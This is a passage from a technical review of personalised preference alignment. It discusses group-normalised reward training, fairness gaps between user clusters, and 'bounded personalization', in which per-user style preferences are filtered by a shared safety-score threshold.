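*PAFO* doesn't need demographic labels either. On Personal-LLM, it defined the minority by support rate. Support rates are easy to calculate in a simulation, but calculating them for real users requires several people to judge the same answers, as in the Community Alignment dataset.

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, tested automatic grouping on records of real people's film choices. They sorted users into clusters by their profiles and trained a language model to pick the film each person watched next from a short list. Standard training rewards an answer for scoring above the average of several answers to the same request. Their version compares the reward with the cluster's history instead:

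training signal = (reward − cluster's past average) / cluster's past standard deviation

The aim is to keep clusters whose preferences are easy to satisfy from outweighing those whose preferences are harder to satisfy. Accuracy rose from 71.9 to 75.7 percent, and the gap between the best- and worst-served clusters narrowed slightly, from 12.5 to 11.3 points. VPL, the method from Poddar and colleagues, reached nearly the same accuracy, 75.3 percent, but its gap was 23.2 points. Personalisation can therefore raise average accuracy while widening the gap. Assigning people to clusters at random removed the gain, so the improvement depended on how people were grouped.

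If a dataset has neither group labels nor user IDs, none of these ways of finding groups will work. The remaining option is Hashimoto and colleagues' approach of focusing on high-loss comparisons, which include careless clicks.

### Whether equal accuracy is the right aim

Equal agreement rates are a poor target by themselves, since a developer can reach them by making predictions worse for the groups the model serves best. They may also be the wrong target when groups differ in how consistently they answer.

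Requiring a Pareto improvement rules out the first problem, but it still allows changes that help only the majority and so widen the gap. Training for the worst-off group can cause large losses for many people in return for a small gain for a few. Which trade is acceptable depends on what is at stake. Four points of accuracy matter less when the model chooses between two tones of voice than when it determines whether poorer students hear about financial aid.

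Developers also have reason not to satisfy some preferences at all. Suppose a few users consistently choose answers that help them harass someone. A reward model that predicts those choices accurately might help a developer recognise harmful requests. But if the developer trains an assistant on the model's scores, those accurate predictions reward the assistant for helping with harassment. Max-min training would be worse, because these users could remain the least satisfied group as long as the assistant refused, and the training would keep optimising for their preferences.

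There are reasons for shared standards besides preventing harm. The correct dose of a medicine doesn't depend on which answer a patient prefers, and a model that scores a false answer lower than some users would is not treating them unfairly. Wang and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour may be preferable for factual information and safety-critical uses. They also warn that people could increasingly receive answers that reflect their existing views, leaving them with less information in common. They recommend that users be able to see which preference group a system has put them in, change it, or opt out.

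Personalisation can unintentionally weaken shared standards. Dong and colleagues found that it lowered reward models' performance on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20 percent. One likely reason is that fitting a model closely to one person's choices does little to preserve what it had learned about correct reasoning or dangerous requests. FaRM's retraining on a narrow set of answers also lowered safety and reasoning scores, which suggests that the problem isn't unique to personalisation.

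Developers need not personalise everything, however. Under Gârbacea's "bounded personalization", style adapts to the user while safety and accuracy rules stay common. One way to build this would be to add a common safety score to each user's personal score. But a strong personal preference could then outweigh safety. If a harmful answer loses 3 points for safety and gains 4 for style, it still comes out ahead. A firmer design uses two steps:

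choose the answer with the highest personal score among those whose common safety score is above a threshold

Personal preferences then cannot override a failure on the common test. Training the personal model also leaves the safety model unchanged, which should avoid the kind of loss Dong and colleagues measured, at least for safety. A similar filter could protect factual accuracy wherever a developer has a reliable way to check it.

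The common safety model is still a shared model, and some users will hold minority views about what is harmful. In the PluriHarms data, the majority's verdict on some requests depended on whether the less consistent annotators were included. A common rule can also work unevenly for people who agree with it, as when one reward model handled the request for a partner's PIN worse in African American Language. To catch both problems, an audit would have to check not only the personal scores but also how often the threshold removes answers that each group considers acceptable and how often it lets through answers that the group considers harmful.
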